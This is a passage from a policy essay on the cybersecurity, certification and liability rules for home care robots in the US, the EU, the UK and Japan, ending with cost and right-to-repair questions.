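The FCC is still deciding how the label will work. It proposes that makers renew their certification every three years, but a committee of interested parties wanted five to reduce the burden on makers. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Robots for older people aren't among the examples, although a hacked one could do at least as much harm as a hacked baby monitor. The public can comment until 23 December 2026.

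Makers don't have to apply for the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark. The Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) adds that the label won't protect a company from lawsuits. Makers therefore can't use certification as an excuse, but cautious ones also have less reason to seek it.

### When a reminder makes the robot a medical device

The imagined robot's legal status in the US depends partly on what it does with the medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a policy of not enforcing its device rules against software that only prompts people to follow a set dosing schedule. It does regulate systems that let a health professional schedule medicine remotely and release it in the home. So the FDA probably wouldn't enforce the rules against a humanoid that only speaks the reminder, but it might if the robot also dispenses the tablets.

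If the FDA treats the robot as a connected medical device, the maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws before it can sell the robot. It must also supply patches and list the robot's software components. These duties are much stronger than those the label would impose. But a false spoken reminder can also lead to an overdose, so the robot's legal category doesn't closely match the danger it poses.

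Some other rules don't apply to robots regulated as medical devices. FDA-regulated devices can't carry the Cyber Trust Mark, and they are exempt from the restriction on foreign robots, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. The EU similarly holds medical devices to their own security requirements instead of the CRA's.

### The American restriction on foreign-produced robots

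On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment that it considers a national security risk. New models of listed equipment generally can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the US. The FCC acted on warnings from security agencies that hostile actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" the robots (FCC, 2026). The agencies' evidence included the Unitree flaws and the break-in that reached thousands of vacuums.

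The restriction covers more than humanoids. It applies to mobile robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their dock and have sensors, software and a network connection. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out that this includes robot vacuums and mowers. A palm-sized toy like Eiliko, which leaked its users' conversations, is too light to be covered.

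All other countries, including allies, count as foreign. A robot counts as domestic only if it is built in an American factory and American parts make up more than 65% of its component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. If $3,600 of the imagined humanoid's $10,000 in parts were imported, it would fail even if it were assembled in California.

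The Department of War can approve exceptions. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the Swedish company Husqvarna got one for its mowers in September. Matic, a Californian company, later got one for a floor cleaner, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Applicants have to describe their owners and suppliers and present a plan for moving production to the US.

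A factory's location is a poor test of whether a robot is secure. An American maker can give every robot the same password, and moving a factory to Texas doesn't fix an insecure cloud server. Restricting where robots are made makes more sense against a supplier that intends to attack its own customers, because testing a robot before sale can't show what a later update will do. But even then, it would be better to examine who controls the updates and servers.

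Congress has also considered the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using robots from China and other designated adversaries but wouldn't ban sales to consumers, according to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*. Another bill, introduced in June, could ban Chinese-made robots from the American market (IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026)).

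Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told a House hearing in July that China was repeating the strategy it had used for drones (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, who leads a Chinese industry alliance, calls the security concerns groundless and says that restrictions may hold back American innovation (Global Times, *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use*). The published Unitree flaws show that the concerns are not groundless, but not that the Chinese government has used those flaws.

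### What the robot standards cover

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that do tasks for people, assist their movements or carry them. It requires makers to identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, first through safer design, then protective devices, and finally instructions and warnings. The hazards include collisions, loss of stability and wrong decisions by the robot.

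ISO 13482 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a maker that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. ISO 13482 had that status under the EU's previous machinery law.

The 2014 edition of ISO's care robot standard addresses accidents and foreseeable misuse, but has no detailed requirements for resisting a deliberate attack. A maker could follow it carefully and still store the robot's force limit where an intruder can change it. The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, added cybersecurity requirements in 2025. ISO has been revising the care robot standard to cover service robots more generally.

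Another project, ISO 25785-1, is for robots that have to balance actively, as most humanoids do. It could help prevent a humanoid from falling when it loses power, but it is for industrial robots, so it wouldn't directly cover a humanoid in a home. It's also unclear how much protection against deliberate attack it will require.

Japan adopted ISO 13482 early, and a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair was certified under it in 2014. Since 2025 Japan has also had a voluntary security label for connected products. Makers can declare for themselves that their products meet its lowest level. China led the work on IEC 63310, a 2025 international standard for robots that support older people in connected homes. The standard mainly covers how well the robots perform their tasks.

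### Support that ends before the robot does

The CRA normally requires at least five years of security support. If people can reasonably expect to use a robot for ten years, its maker is supposed to support it for about that long. However, the maker estimates how long the robot will be used and has an obvious reason to keep that estimate short. UK law requires the maker to publish a support period but sets no minimum, so one year would be lawful.

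American law could interrupt software updates. FCC rules normally prohibit changes to listed equipment, including its software. The commission has waived this rule for previously authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). A foreign-produced humanoid bought in December 2026 therefore has guaranteed permission to receive security patches for little more than two years. The FCC may extend the waiver, and it would be strange not to, since a security rule would otherwise block fixes for known flaws.

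The CRA requires a maker that is about to close to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Embodied did much the same when it told families that their Moxie robots would stop working. A warning gives families time to find other care, but it doesn't keep the servers running. The act encourages makers to consider releasing their code when support ends, but none of the laws discussed here requires a maker to deposit its code and keys with someone who could take over.

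Robots already in homes get the least protection. If a maker sold 10,000 humanoids a year in the EU from January 2026, nearly 20,000 would be in homes before the CRA's product duties begin. Those robots wouldn't have to meet the duties unless someone substantially modified them. The reporting duty does cover them, so the maker may have to report attacks on robots it wasn't required to design securely.

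The EU applies its compliance date to each unit, so a humanoid that the maker first supplies in 2028 must comply even if the model dates from 2026. The American restriction applies only to new models, so shops can keep importing and selling previously authorised robots, including those with flaws like the ones that led to the restriction.

### Who pays when an attacker causes an injury?

Suppose an attacker uses a shared key to take control of the humanoid in Germany, and its arm breaks the woman's wrist. The attacker is responsible but may be impossible to find. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, she can claim compensation from the maker without proving that it was careless, but she has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

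The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. A third party's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability, so the maker couldn't pay an injured person less because a criminal had exploited a flaw in its robot. A maker can also be liable for failing to provide a security update needed for safety.

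An injured person who can't inspect the robot's software could still find all this difficult to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A breach of the Machinery Regulation's tampering rules could therefore help the injured person win compensation, as well as expose the maker to a penalty.

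The outcome is less certain if the intruder was a grandson who knew her password. The robot may have worked as designed, so a court would have to decide whether a care robot is reasonably safe if a password is all someone needs to control its arms. If the intruder only frightened her with false news of a death, she could claim for medically recognised psychological harm but not for ordinary distress. The directive doesn't cover loss of privacy alone, though data protection law might.

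If the maker is outside the EU, she may be able to claim from the importer or, in some cases, the company that stored and shipped the robot. If they have all gone out of business, she may get nothing. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but the directive doesn't require them to. It also doesn't require makers of home robots to carry insurance, whereas EU law requires makers of medical devices to have enough money or insurance to cover likely claims.

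Her position would be different elsewhere. British courts still use a 1987 law that wasn't written with software updates in mind. In the US, her position would depend on state law, and a maker may argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crime. Public warnings about the same flaw would make that argument much weaker.

### Cost, and the right to repair

In 2022 the European Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) would cost about €29 billion in total, or 2% of the affected market's turnover. It expected the rules to prevent €180–290 billion of losses from security incidents each year. The Commission proposed the law, so its forecasts are weak evidence that the benefits will exceed the cost. But even if the benefits were a fifth of the lower estimate, they would exceed the estimated cost within a year.

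The average understates the cost for small companies. If testing and paperwork cost €300,000 for each model (an invented figure), a maker of 10,000 robots would pay €30 per robot, and a maker of 250 would pay €1,200. Strict rules could therefore leave only a few large makers, with more homes dependent on each one's servers. Cheaper testing for small companies would be better than exempting them, because their robots can injure people just as badly.

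Repair is harder to reconcile with security. Makers argue that locked software keeps intruders, careless owners and poorly trained repairers from removing a robot's force limit. Repair campaigners reply that the lock can make an expensive robot useless when the company stops supporting it. In 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group US PIRG backed a model law that would make American companies disclose how long they will support connected products and tell owners when support ends.

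Since 31 July 2026, the EU has required makers of products on a set list to offer repairs. The list doesn't include humanoids. It includes vacuum cleaners, but it relies on 2013 design rules that exclude robotic ones. The Product Liability Directive could discourage independent businesses from keeping old robots running, because someone who substantially modifies a robot and then supplies it to others can become liable as its manufacturer. An ordinary repair doesn't normally create this liability.

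Makers could largely meet both demands by locking only the safety controller. An owner or a new company could then replace the conversation software or the cloud service but could not raise the force limit. Makers would have to separate the safety functions from everything else, which none of these laws specifically requires.
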